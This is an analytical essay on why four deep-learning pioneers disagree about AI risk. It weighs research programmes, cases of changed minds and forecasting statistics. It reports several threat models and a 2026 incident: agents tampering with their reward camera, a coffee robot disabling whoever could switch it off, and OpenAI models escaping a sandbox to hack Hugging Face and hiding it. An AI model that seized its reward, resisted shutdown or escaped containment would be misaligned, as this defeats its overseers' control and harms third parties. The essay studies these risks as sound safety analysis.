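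This leaves open the possibility of building a friendly AI, but it implies that friendly AIs would have to compete with other AIs, and it gives no reason to expect them to win. One reader was shocked that Schmidhuber had not concluded that nobody should publish such code.

The following year, Schmidhuber still expected rapid change. In *Philosophers & futurists, catch up* (2012), he argued that self-improving AI was already further along than many philosophers realised. Schmidhuber (2012) also observed that the gaps between notable events in human history seemed to be shrinking towards zero within a few decades, though he wondered whether this only reflected how people remember the past.

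By 2018 he was more reassuring about what would follow. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that AIs would probably surpass people in almost every important way within a few decades and would become curious scientists. At first they would be fascinated by life and their own origins. "Once they understand it, they lose interest," he said, and after that they would learn most from one another. He thought this loss of interest would give people some long-term protection. In the podcast released in January 2025, he put more emphasis on their fascination as a reason for AIs to protect life.

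Throughout these years Schmidhuber has expected AIs with many different goals to improve themselves, compete and spread beyond human control, but his view of the successful ones' goals has changed. In 2011 he thought they could have any goal that helped them multiply. Since then he has described them as scientists, which his 2011 argument gives no reason to expect. He could reply that curiosity helps with almost any goal, but an AI that studies people only to build more factories will stop studying them once it knows enough to build the factories.

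A forecaster in 2022 could have worked out from the 2008 formula that curious AIs would grow bored with people, but not that these AIs would protect people.

### Does curiosity protect people?

Suppose an AI needs 1,000 units of storage for its record of human life. As it learns, this falls to 700, then 600, then 590, and it can go no lower. The AI's reward at each step is the amount of storage saved, so it earns 300, 100 and 10, and then nothing. The total is 1,000 minus 590, or 410, however the AI learns.

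People keep doing new things, so the record would grow, but an AI that understood people well could predict much of what they did next. Schmidhuber says a curious agent will also get bored with a subject when it could learn other things more easily. He expects AIs to find other AIs more interesting than people. If he is right, the AI will turn to them long before it has learned everything about us.

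Even while an AI remains curious about people, it may not treat them kindly. Biologists are curious about frogs and have dissected many of them. Schmidhuber's formula rewards any experiment that produces data the agent can learn from, and a famine or a war would produce plenty. The first rule of his 2008 design is to store all data, which he calls "holy." An AI could follow this rule by preserving its records of people without protecting the people themselves.

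A better argument for his view is that extinction is permanent, and a living species may help answer questions that nobody has thought of yet. A curious AI that understood this would have a reason to keep some people alive, but a small captive population could be enough. Scientists who work to save wild gorillas usually want more for them than that, because they care about gorillas as well as being curious about them.

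Nor does indifference offer much protection. Most builders have no interest in ants, but they still dig up ants' nests when they lay foundations.

### Agents that seize their reward

In 2022 Hutter, Michael Cohen and Michael Osborne published a much more worrying argument in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. It concerns agents that, like AIXI, learn how an unknown world produces their rewards and plan far ahead to maximise them.

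Cohen and Hutter explain the argument with an example in an article that The Decoder republished. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 to show how good the world is. A camera reads the number and gives it to the agent as a reward. So far the reward has always matched both the number on the box and the number the camera reads, so the agent can't tell which one determines the reward. It can find out by putting a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The reward is then 1, whatever the box shows, and from then on the agent tries to control what the camera reads.

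It would then want to make sure that nobody ever removed the paper. If its defences have a 99.9% chance of holding each year, they have only about a 37% chance of holding for 1,000 years. Raising the yearly chance to 99.99% raises the chance over 1,000 years to about 90%. The agent can always use more energy to make its defences a little safer, and the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* quotes Cohen as saying that such an agent would always choose to do so. It would therefore compete with people for all the energy on Earth.

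The argument relies on six assumptions, which Cohen restates in the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*:

1. The agent is at least as good as people at thinking of hypotheses about how its world works.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on them.
3. It has no strong built-in bias against the hypothesis that reward depends on the physical signal.
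4. It can test that hypothesis cheaply.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out some achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a weaker one at any game that it is possible to win.

Cohen accepts that some agents would break these assumptions. An agent that has only ever played chess might break the third by never considering that its rewards come from a computer's memory. An agent that cares only about the near future might break the fourth by deciding that the experiment is not worth doing. The second might fail for agents that developers train to stay close to human behaviour. Even after allowing for such cases, and for laws that might ban dangerous agents, Cohen puts the chance of an existential catastrophe above 35% if human-level AI arrives by 2070. In his calculation, one condition for a worldwide ban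 is that Schmidhuber either retires in time or cannot find anywhere he wants to live that would allow him to do the work.

The argument is strongest for agents like AIXI, which maximise reward by definition, and weaker for trained neural networks. Critics say that rewarding a system during training does not necessarily make reward its goal, just as most people do not devote their lives to maximising dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. Cohen replies that people also have innate desires, and that an agent given 50 attempts at each of many unfamiliar video games can play well only if it works out what earns points. The video game example shows that a capable agent must be able to pursue reward, but not that it will do so in everything it does.

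The Gödel machine's protection against bogus goals would not help here. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, recommend a similar protection, in which an agent judges plans by its current reward function and so gains nothing from changing it. Cohen objects that the agent could still tamper with the observations the function uses. A Gödel machine's usual utility function adds up reward signals from its environment, so covering the camera could raise its utility without changing its goals. Schmidhuber noticed a similar problem in 2003. He wrote that in some environments, which he called "uninteresting", a machine could get the most reward by stimulating its own pleasure centre as fast as possible, and might then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

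### Rivals, customers and space

Schmidhuber expects a better outcome, partly because he thinks a single superintelligence is unrealistic and predicts trillions of AIs of different kinds. An AI that tried to take all the energy on Earth would then meet rivals strong enough to stop it. But this would protect people only if some rivals had the goal of protecting them, or if the AIs agreed on rules that also covered people. In 2011 Schmidhuber expected competition for resources to decide which AIs survived, and Hinton gave much the same idea as a reason for fear in his Romanes Lecture. A reader of the 2011 interview also objected that a machine able to become vastly more intelligent than people within days might have no serious rivals at first.

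Schmidhuber argues that commercial pressure will lead companies to build friendly AI because customers want it. That is true of many products, but customers can only reward what they notice. An AI that learns from customers' ratings could either please the customers or take control of the ratings, and Cohen and Hutter's agent faces the same choice with its camera. Schmidhuber also expects AIs to eventually have their own goals and no longer need customers, which would weaken the pressure.

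In 2023 he signed an open letter supporting open-source AI, which anyone can run and modify, and said that open-source AI would challenge the dominance of large technology companies. It may well stop a few companies from controlling everything, but it would also let anyone give a self-improving AI any goal. In 2011 he gave this as his reason for thinking that nobody could ensure all AIs were friendly.

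Schmidhuber also points out that most resources are not on Earth. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the rest of the solar system gets two billion times as much solar energy as our planet. An AI that cared about people even slightly could therefore leave them all of Earth's sunlight and lose almost nothing, but one that did not care would have no reason to do so. It would also have to build its first rockets and factories on Earth, using energy and materials that people also need.

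## Testing the link over time, between pairs of researchers and on the 2026 incidents

Schmidhuber already expected in 2011 that AI would escape human control, and he is no more alarmed now. Hinton and Bengio did become alarmed, though their research had stayed much the same for decades. Any explanation of a scientist's view of the risk based on his research programme has to account for how his view could change without a change in the programme.

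### Hinton in 2015

In 2015 Hinton gave the keynote at a meeting of AI researchers at the Royal Society in London. Afterwards he got talking to Bostrom, who had also come to speak. Raffi Khatchadourian, who was there to profile Bostrom for The New Yorker, describes the conversation near the end of *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015).

Hinton said he didn't expect AI before 2070 and that he was "in the camp that is hopeless." Bostrom asked whether he meant that AI would not be a cause for good. Hinton answered that political systems would use it to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why, then, he was doing the research. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that the prospect of discovery was too sweet.

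Khatchadourian asked Hinton whether people could control an AI. Hinton said that was like asking whether a child can control his parents. He said a baby can control its mother because of biological hardwiring, but less intelligent things don't have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones.

Hinton already doubted that people could control a superior AI eight years before he went public with his fears. His timeline changed much more. In 2015 he thought AI was at least 55 years away, but by September 2026 he thought the danger might be ten years away or less. His main concern also shifted from governments misusing AI to the AI itself.

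Hinton's argument about digital and analog computers bears on how soon machines will surpass people, the question on which his view changed most. That supports a link between his research and his alarm. The link is limited because he doubted that people could control such machines before he had the argument, and the comparison he used, with parents and children, does not draw on neural networks.

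Earlier that day Bostrom had complained that people tend to think the problem of control is either hopeless or so easy that it will solve itself. He said both opinions imply that nobody needs to make an effort now. Hinton called the problem hopeless and carried on with his research. Four years later, LeCun argued in public that it was fairly easy.

### The 2019 debate

In 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Scientific American* that intelligence does not by itself produce a drive to dominate. LeCun shared the article on Facebook, where he debated it with Russell, Bengio and others. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange.

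Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch it off on the way, but the robot can press a button that switches off that person first. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 point and the chance of being switched off is 1%. Ignoring the button earns the robot 0.99 points on average, while pressing it earns 1. The best plan is therefore to press it, even though nobody gave the robot a wish to survive or a dislike of people.

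Zador replied that attacking people is risky because they retaliate. If pressing the button had a 5% chance of bringing someone who would stop the robot, pressing it would be worth only 0.95 points, and the robot wouldn't do it. Russell answered that his example contained no such risk. Both were right, because the example proves that a machine can have a reason to attack someone without any survival instinct, but it can't show how often a real machine would find an attack worthwhile. Zador's argument also weakens as machines become more powerful, since retaliation is then less likely to work.

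LeCun argued more like an engineer. He wrote that a robot sent to fetch coffee no longer has a reason to survive once it has delivered it. In his view, designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to build a superintelligent machine without safeguards in its objective, and rather incompetent to leave no way to add more later. If the safeguards failed, he argued, a second machine designed only to stop the rogue one would always beat it, given similar computing power. He thought machines would be much easier to control than people because engineers can change a machine's objective directly, while laws and schools can only influence a person from outside.

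LeCun pointed out that Facebook, where he worked, had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell took this as evidence for his own side, because the company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun found it unremarkable, because he thought people always discover bad side effects and correct them. They agreed about what had happened at Facebook but not about whether people would have time to correct a mistake in a much more powerful system.

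LeCun's position in 2019 was already close to that of his 2022 paper. He wanted an objective with built-in safeguards and a part that people could train. But he had not yet published the full design, and he wrote that nobody had a good design for a machine that could invent new strategies for an objective in the real world. Until someone had at least the beginnings of one, he said, those in the debate were "arguing about the sex of angels." His confidence that such machines would be safe therefore came before his detailed plan for building one, so the plan may have strengthened that confidence but can't have been its original cause.

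### What Bengio already knew

Bengio acted as a moderator in 2019 and took a position between Russell and LeCun. He thought it was reasonable to expect people to learn to give AI the right objectives, though this was not certain, and he thought very capable machines were not coming soon. He suggested that perhaps LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success and Russell was not. Bengio was more worried that a greedy person or company would release a dangerous AI on purpose.

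But he also objected on technical grounds to one of LeCun's safeguards. LeCun had suggested that if an AI became too clever for people to set its objectives, they could build an equally powerful AI to do it. He compared this to a generative adversarial network, or GAN, a method that Bengio's laboratory introduced in 2014. In a GAN, a generator makes artificial pictures and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones, so each improves by competing with the other.

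Bengio replied that discriminators tend to be biased. If the discriminator stops learning while the generator continues, the generator finds one kind of picture that gets a high score and makes little else. More generally, a system trained heavily against a fixed evaluator will learn to exploit the evaluator's errors. Byrnes made the same objection to LeCun's fixed cost functions four years later.

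Bengio also liked Russell's idea that an AI should be uncertain about its objectives and avoid actions it estimates might do harm. Scientist AI now includes a similar caution.

This is some of the best evidence that research shaped one of the four men's views of risk. Bengio wrote it three years before ChatGPT, when he had no alarm to justify, and he drew on a detail of how networks learn that he knew from his own laboratory. It also shows how little effect such knowledge can have, since he saw a flaw in a proposed safeguard and concluded only that much more research was needed.

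### A constant programme and a new opinion

A research programme that stays the same could explain why the same news changed one person's mind and not another's, but it can't by itself explain a change of mind.

Suppose two researchers each think there is a 5% chance that human-level AI is less than 20 years away. Then a chatbot appears that can talk sensibly about almost anything. One researcher thinks such a chatbot is ten times as likely to appear now if human-level AI is near as if it is far off. His odds rise from 1:19 to 10:19, a chance of about 34%. The other thinks fluent conversation has no bearing on the problems that remain, so he considers the chatbot equally likely either way and stays at 5%.

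Hinton and Bengio reacted to LLMs like the researcher who went to 34%. Hinton thought predicting words well requires understanding, and Bengio had been waiting for a network that could reason. LeCun reacted like the researcher who stayed at 5%, because he thought a machine had to learn how the physical world works before it could be very intelligent.

This explanation could fit almost any reaction. If ChatGPT had alarmed LeCun, one could say that he had listed the missing parts of an intelligent machine and so was the first to notice how few were left. The explanation is much more convincing if a researcher said beforehand what evidence he was waiting for.

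From 2017 Bengio described deliberate reasoning as the missing ability, and he shortened his timeline within months of seeing signs of it. In 2019 LeCun was waiting for a machine that could invent its own strategies in the real world. The agents of 2026 do this quite often, and LeCun is as calm as before. He could reply that an LLM in a loop isn't the machine he meant, because it has no fixed objective to plan by. That reply would be consistent with his research, but it would also mean that the evidence he asked for hasn't arrived yet. Hinton's programme is harder to test this way because in 2015 he gave only a date. He worked out the comparison with digital computers while his opinion was changing.

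### Six pairs

If similar research led to similar opinions, the men whose research has most in common should agree. Four people make six pairs:

| Pair | Common ground in research | Will AI have its own goals? | Can people keep control? | Is the danger grave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton and Bengio | Learned features that give words their meaning | Agree | Roughly agree | Agree |
| Hinton and LeCun | Brain-inspired networks; energy | Disagree | Disagree | Disagree |
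| Hinton and Schmidhuber | Little beyond backpropagation | Agree | Roughly agree | Disagree |
| Bengio and LeCun | Adding planning and reasoning to networks | Disagree | Agree that a better design could work | Disagree |
| Bengio and Schmidhuber | Networks for sequences such as sentences | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |
| LeCun and Schmidhuber | A world model and a part that plans with it | Disagree | Disagree | Agree |

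Hinton and LeCun have much in common. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), a dialogue about progress in AI, LeCun recalls that he, Hinton and Bengio were trying to revive interest in neural networks fifteen years earlier. Hinton had been looking for the brain's learning rule, and LeCun's convolutional network was inspired by biology. Their main scientific disagreement now is about how much a network can learn from text. That could explain why Hinton expects superhuman AI sooner than LeCun does, but not why he doubts that anyone could control it, since a machine that learned from video might be just as hard to control.

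LeCun and Schmidhuber both want a machine that learns a world model and plans with it, and neither is afraid of it, but their reasons contradict each other. LeCun is calm because he expects people to choose the machine's goals. Schmidhuber expects machines to choose their own goals, and is calm because he thinks they will be interested in things other than people. If Schmidhuber is right about the goals, LeCun's reason is wrong. Schmidhuber's views on goals and control are much closer to Hinton's than to LeCun's.

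Hinton and Bengio agree about the danger although they spent most of their careers on different questions, which is some evidence against a link between research and views on risk. The evidence is weaker because Bengio took the argument about digital computers from Hinton's Cambridge lecture, and because their research overlapped. Both had shown that a network could learn useful features of words or names by predicting what comes next.

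Some researchers outside the group have programmes even closer to LeCun's or Schmidhuber's. Byrnes shares many of LeCun's assumptions about how advanced AI will work, but expects LeCun's agent to try to escape. Hutter developed universal AI in Schmidhuber's laboratory and later co-wrote a paper arguing that such agents would seize control of their rewards. In both cases, people with nearly the same idea of how an intelligent machine would work disagree about whether to fear it. This is strong evidence against the idea that a research programme determines how worried a researcher will be.

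### How easily four people fit a pattern

One suggestive pattern in the table is that planning with a world model is central to the research of LeCun and Schmidhuber, who are not worried about AI risk, and was not central to that of Hinton or Bengio, who are. Perhaps people who design the whole agent feel they understand it better.

With only four people, however, a pattern like this is easy to find by chance. Each man either has a trait or lacks it, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possible arrangements. Suppose the trait has nothing to do with AI risk and each man is equally likely to have it or not. All 16 arrangements are then equally likely, and two of them match the split: Hinton and Bengio have the trait and the others don't, or the other way round. The chance of a match is

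2/16 = 1/8

Someone looking for an explanation will try more than one trait. If he tries ten, and they are independent of one another, the chance that at least one matches is

1 − (7/8)¹⁰ ≈ 0.74

So someone who checked enough traits would probably find one that perfectly matched the split over AI risk, even if none of the traits mattered. For example, working at a Canadian university matches the split just as well as working on world models does. Hinton made his name in Toronto and Bengio in Montreal, while LeCun works in New York and Schmidhuber in Switzerland and Saudi Arabia.

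The comparison would be much stronger with more researchers. If eight researchers split four against four in their views, a random trait would match that split only once in 128 tries, and the chance that at least one of ten traits matched would be about 8%. With four researchers, it is more useful to check whether each man's reasons come from his work.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In 2026 all four men could react to the same event. OpenAI was testing some of its models in a sandbox that should have had no internet connection. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that the models escaped to the internet and used a previously unknown software flaw to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. No employee had told them to do this, and for several days nobody at OpenAI knew. Ma describes the July attack as the coordinated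 work of hundreds of agents. In September OpenAI disclosed more hacks, some of them after it had added safeguards.

In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, published on 11 September, Bengio blames the incidents on how developers train the models. He points to reinforcement learning and the imitation of people, the two sources of unwanted goals that Scientist AI is meant to avoid. After training, he argues, a model keeps behaving as if the rewards were still coming, and a larger model that trains for longer is better at finding ways to get them, including cheating. He also argues that agents with overlapping goals benefit from communicating.

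He expects such behaviour to become more severe as models improve, unless developers change how they train them. In *AI Is at a Turning Point*, published in *Time* that week, Bengio (2026) called the incidents a preview of losing control of AI. RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026) reports that he wants guardrails like those on nuclear weapons.

Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that LeCun told Fortune he had "zero concerns" about the incidents, which he blamed on the sandboxes. He said that the agents did exactly what people had asked them to do, that the sandboxes were leaky and horribly designed, and that the incidents were totally preventable. He added that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity.

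OpenAI's findings support both men. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company saw models escaping their sandbox in late May and let the evaluation continue. That was bad management, and stopping the test might well have prevented the attack. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company first treated the attack mainly as a security problem and later concluded that the models had turned to misaligned strategies, meaning ones that went against their developers' intentions, to solve hard tasks. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with LeCun's claim that the models did exactly what people had asked.

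The two explanations are compatible, because a break-in requires both an agent that tries to escape and a sandbox it can escape. Suppose agents try to escape in 10 out of 100 test runs and succeed in half of those, so there are five escapes. Halving the attempts through better training would reduce this to two or three on average, and so would halving the success rate through better sandboxes. We can't tell from a single incident which of the two is the real cause.

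The disagreement matters more for the future. If LeCun is right, engineers can improve sandboxes at least as quickly as agents get better at escaping from them. The hacks that followed OpenAI's extra safeguards are some evidence against this, although those safeguards may have been badly designed too. A fairer test would be for LeCun to name a sandbox he considers sound before anyone puts a very capable agent in it, because people can call any sandbox badly designed once an agent has escaped.

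### Do the explanations come from the research?

LeCun blamed the break-in on the people who built the sandboxes, though he could have used it to recommend his own design. His response fits his comparison between AI and jet engines better than it fits his theory of intelligence. Someone who had read only his 2022 paper would probably have expected him to blame the models, because they have no fixed costs that rule out harmful plans, and in 2023 he called LLMs intrinsically unsafe. People can also reach his conclusion without his theory. As Forlini notes, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who is not a computer scientist, also held OpenAI's management responsible.

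Bengio's explanation is more closely connected to his work. Much of it appears in his 2025 paper on Scientist AI, but he wrote that paper because he was already worried, so that part can't have caused his worry. The idea that a system will exploit the weaknesses of whatever judges it, however, goes back at least to his 2019 reply to LeCun.

Ma reports that Hinton told *The Atlantic* the agents had worked together and conspired to hide from the researchers what they had done. Hinton told *The Guardian* that people a few years ago dismissed the idea of rogue agents that learn to talk to each other as science fiction, and Constantin quotes him as concluding, "And it's all happened."

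The break-in supports Hinton's fear of subgoals, but not his argument about digital minds. In that argument, digital models have a special advantage because copies can pool what they learn by averaging their weights. Agents that coordinate by sending messages are using something much closer to language, which Hinton regards as the slow method that people are limited to. The reasons to worry about the break-in don't depend on his comparison of brains with computers.

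Schmidhuber does not appear to have commented publicly on the incidents. His early papers describe a machine that acquires resources because they would increase its reward, so the incidents would not surprise a reader of those papers. Since he thought in 2011 that attempts to make all AIs friendly were doomed, he could accept Bengio's whole explanation of the incidents and still not share Bengio's alarm.

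The economist Joshua Gans had been an optimist who thought society should wait for evidence of serious harm before slowing AI down. In August 2026, after reading an outside analysis of the Hugging Face incident, he wrote in *It's worse* that the evidence had arrived and that he had to change his beliefs (Gans, 2026). By contrast, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton each found support for what they already thought. By then they had been defending their positions in public for years, so we can't use their reactions to separate the influence of their research from the influence of everything they had said since.

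### Maternal instincts

By August 2025, Hinton's best hope for surviving superintelligence was to give AI maternal instincts. Fortune (2025) reports that he told a conference that month that people should stop trying to dominate AI, and that technology companies should give it these instincts so that it would protect people as a mother protects her baby. This was the exception he had mentioned to Khatchadourian in 2015, as an aside in a pessimistic answer, when he said that a baby can control its mother because of biological hardwiring.

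LeCun replied on LinkedIn that Hinton was "basically proposing a simplified version" of LeCun's long-standing design, according to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*. He named submission to humans and empathy as the two most important guardrails. The Decoder also reports some of his simpler rules, such as not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. He compared all of these to animal instincts.

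LeCun's claim to have had the idea earlier is fair. In a passage of his 2022 paper that Byrnes quotes, he suggests that a machine could be motivated towards empathy by feeling good when it perceives joy in nearby humans. He would put this instinct in the part of the agent that training cannot change. Hinton's proposal has no comparable design, and the models he worries about are LLMs, which have no separate place for an instinct.

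But the two proposals differ in who is in charge. Hinton seems to accept that a superintelligence will make the decisions, and wants it to make them for our benefit, as a mother does. If her baby reaches for a kitchen knife, she takes it away even if the baby objects. LeCun wants machines to be both submissive and empathetic, but he would need a further rule for cases like this one, where submission would mean handing over the knife and empathy would mean refusing.

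Hinton, who is very worried, and LeCun, who is not worried at all, therefore propose similar machines, which would act in the world with built-in concern for people. Bengio shares Hinton's fears but wants to start with a machine that has no goals of its own, so the four men's remedies do not divide according to how worried they are.

Is it easier to predict the four men's remedies from their research than to predict how worried they are? One test could give a reader of their pre-2023 scientific papers four unlabelled answers to AI risk and ask which man gave each: built-in drives with strict guardrails, a predictor that weighs hypotheses, maternal instincts, and curious AIs that lose interest in us. The last is a forecast rather than a remedy, since Schmidhuber doesn't think anything needs fixing. There are 24 ways to match the answers to the men, so a random guess would get all four right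 about 4% of the time.

The reader would probably match the predictor to Bengio and the curious AIs to Schmidhuber. The other two are harder to match, because nothing in Hinton's work on learning rules points to maternal instincts, and a reader who remembered the passage on empathy might well attribute them to LeCun. Two confident matches out of four is still better than the reader could do when inferring from the research how worried each man is. Byrnes and Hutter show how easily someone with a similar programme can reach the opposite conclusion about risk.

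This is because a scientist who is asked how to make AI safe will usually suggest something he knows how to build, whether the danger worries him deeply or he regards it as a routine engineering problem. Political remedies depend less on such expertise. Hinton wants independent evaluators to test models, and told *The Atlantic* that regulation should work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes. Constantin reports that the global body Hinton and Bengio called for in October 2026 would write rules for confining models with hacking skills and keep a record of failures. LeCun's explanation of the break-in also implies a need for better containment.

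## Whether being proved right before encouraged dissent

For years, most of Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and Schmidhuber's colleagues thought neural networks were a dead end, but neural networks later became the dominant approach in AI. A vindicated contrarian, meaning someone who held a minority scientific view for years and later proved to be right, might trust his own judgement more the next time he holds a minority view. If so, the four men's boldness about AI risk may come less from the content of their research than from the way colleagues once dismissed it.

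### The unpopular years

LeCun took up neural networks as an engineering student in Paris. Most researchers then considered the idea hopeless, according to DT Next's *An AI pioneer warns the tech ‘herd’ is marching*, a reprint of a January 2026 *New York Times* article. In *Computer scientist Yann LeCun*, an interview for the *Financial Times*, Heikkilä describes the subject as taboo and practically dead at the time. Backpropagation revived interest in it in the late 1980s, but by the late 1990s most researchers had moved on to methods with tidier mathematics.

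Hinton recalls in Sana's podcast *Rethinking AI's power and limits* that very few people worked on neural networks from the 1970s to the 2000s. He considers this partly lucky, because those few could pick the very best students. In 2004 he won Canadian funding for a small research group that included LeCun and Bengio. As late as 2012, reviewers for a leading computer-vision conference recommended rejecting a paper from LeCun's laboratory, although its network had set records on standard tests. LeCun withdrew the paper in protest.

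Opinion then changed very quickly. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says that basically every mobile speech recogniser used a neural network within eighteen months of the first papers showing that deep learning improved speech recognition. Image recognition followed in 2013. Bengio's work on language took longer to be accepted. By Hinton's account, linguists began to believe in representing words as lists of learned numbers about ten years after Bengio showed that this worked on real text.

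Schmidhuber was proved right but had a grievance about credit. He and Hochreiter published LSTM in 1997, and it reached Android phones around 2015. In 2011 his laboratory's convolutional network beat people at recognising traffic signs, a year before Hinton's students won the ImageNet competition. When LeCun, Bengio and Hinton reviewed deep learning for *Nature* in 2015, Schmidhuber published a critique complaining that they cited one another heavily and left out people who had invented the field's main methods. LeCun answers such complaints in *Meta's AI guru LeCun* by saying that "it's very easy to do flag-planting."

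### Trusting one's own judgement

Hinton told Sana that he chooses problems by looking for something that everybody agrees on but feels slightly wrong to him. He then tries to write a small program that shows why it is wrong. For example, most people expected a network to perform worse if half its neurons were randomly switched off for each training example. It does at first, but it ends up performing better on new examples.

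Hinton also thinks people get bad intuitions by believing everything they hear, and that it is better to have a strong picture of the world and reject whatever doesn't fit. He admits that this can lead to serious mistakes, such as his own belief in Boltzmann machines. He says people with good intuitions should trust them, and that it doesn't matter what people with bad ones do. The second claim sounds like a joke, and it isn't true, because people with bad intuitions can do much better by copying people with good ones. But both groups feel equally sure of themselves.

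LeCun is blunter. He told Heikkilä that he is "pretty good at guessing" which technologies will work. Some people at Meta wanted him to stop saying that LLMs are a dead end on the way to superintelligence, but he refused to change his mind just "because some dude thinks I'm wrong. I'm not wrong."

Schmidhuber has said less about dissent in general, though his campaign over credit shows that he will contradict the most honoured people in his field. Bengio is the exception, because he partly blames his earlier calm about AI on motivated reasoning, and so his dissent began when he distrusted his own judgement.

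### Confidence, security and temperament

People may become overconfident after they succeed. In *Learning to Be Overconfident* (2001), the economists Simon Gervais and Terrance Odean modelled traders who judge their ability from their own results but take too much credit for their successes. In their model, a trader who starts well comes to overrate himself, and only longer experience corrects this. Traders get results all the time, but a scientist who bets his career on neural networks may wait thirty years for one, so the correction may never come.

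People can also choose which results to count. *Disposed to Be Overconfident* (Gödker, Jin and Odean, 2021) reports an experiment in which investors judged their ability by the gains and losses they had realised, not by their whole portfolio. Suppose someone buys two shares at $100 each, sells one at $110 and keeps the other while it falls to $70. He has lost $20 overall but can judge himself by the $10 gain. A researcher can similarly avoid counting an unsuccessful idea as a failure by saying that it will work eventually. Hinton has not done this with Boltzmann machines. He told Sana that he was wrong about them as a theory of the brain, although he is still proudest of their learning algorithm.

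The dates fit poorly with the idea that success taught the four men to dissent, which would have made them bolder after about 2012. Schmidhuber was already saying in 2011, before most of the field had accepted deep learning, that attempts to make all AIs friendly seemed doomed. Hinton doubted in 2015 that people could control a superior AI, but he did not campaign about it until 2023, more than a decade after his students' victory. LeCun fits better, since he argued about AI risk on Facebook a few months after he received the Turing Award.

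Fame and a secure job also make dissent less risky. LeCun agreed to join Facebook in 2013 only if he could keep his post at New York University, so he would still have a job if he fell out with Facebook. Hinton was 75 when he left Google to speak freely. Security helps explain the timing of their statements but not their views, and most tenured professors never contradict their whole field.

Temperament is another possible explanation. Anyone who hated being in a minority had good reason to leave neural networks in the 1990s, so the people who didn't mind were the ones who stayed. Hinton grew up in an atheist family and thought the religious belief he met at school was nonsense. He later thought the same of the standard theory in AI, that thinking consists of applying logical rules to symbols. As a student, LeCun read a debate in which the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that people are born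 with a capacity for language, and decided that Chomsky must be wrong.

Neither of them had had any success yet, which suggests that they dissented because of temperament. But they told these stories decades later, and a man who has won an argument with his whole profession probably remembers disagreeing with it better than agreeing.

### Forecasters who predict the unlikely

The four men's success also affects how seriously other people take them, but Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. They support this with a mathematical model, two laboratory experiments and a survey of professional forecasters.

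Suppose, for example, that 5 quarters in every 100 bring an extreme change in inflation. A careful forecaster, who predicts one only when the evidence is strong, makes two predictions and is right once. A reckless forecaster makes 30 and is right four times. The reckless forecaster has four times as many successes, but also 26 false alarms. Counting both false alarms and missed changes, the careful forecaster made 5 mistakes and the reckless one made 27.

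The real forecasters were economists whose predictions of interest rates and inflation *The Wall Street Journal* published. According to Daily Speculations, a finance blog, the data ran from mid-2002 to mid-2005, and an outcome counted as extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the average prediction. Forecasters who correctly predicted more of these outcomes tended to have larger errors overall. The correlation was 0.53, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

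Denrell (2013), in *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, describes an analyst who correctly predicted six extreme outcomes, more than anyone else, but had the worst record of all. This analyst's forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others. Another forecaster, Sung Won Sohn, was one of the few to foresee a rise in inflation. He credited his forecast to a visit to a Californian company that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the previous two periods, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

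Daily Speculations objects that three years is a short period and that the result is almost automatic, because people who make extreme forecasts will correctly predict more extreme outcomes and also make larger errors. The first objection is fair, but the second mostly restates Denrell and Fang's point that a reckless method can produce impressive successes.

NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* reports that Fang extends the warning to people who correctly predict the rise of a disruptive technology. The warning applies only partly to deep learning, because these four men did much of the work that made neural networks succeed, whereas economists can't make inflation rise to prove their forecasts right. Denrell himself contrasts sprinting, which nobody wins without skill, with trading, in which luck matters a great deal.

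Building a network that can read cheques is more a test of skill. The decades-long bet that such networks would beat every other method relied more on luck, because so much depended on hardware. Hinton told Sana that he and his colleagues expected computers to get perhaps 100 times faster, and had no idea the figure would be something like a billion.

### What a past success is worth

Suppose 100 scientists each back one fringe idea. Twenty are good judges, whose ideas succeed 30% of the time. The other 80 succeed 5% of the time. The number of scientists who turn out to be right is then

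20 × 0.30 + 80 × 0.05 = 6 + 4 = 10

Six of the ten scientists who turned out to be right are good judges. That is 60%, compared with 20% of the whole group.

The result depends on how many ideas people back. If each of the 80 poorer judges backs ten ideas, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. About 32 of them will then have a success, and good judges will make up only 6 of the 38 people who have one, or 16%. A success is then slight evidence against someone's judgement, as Denrell and Fang would expect. Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and Schmidhuber are more like the scientists who backed one idea each, since they stayed with neural networks for decades.

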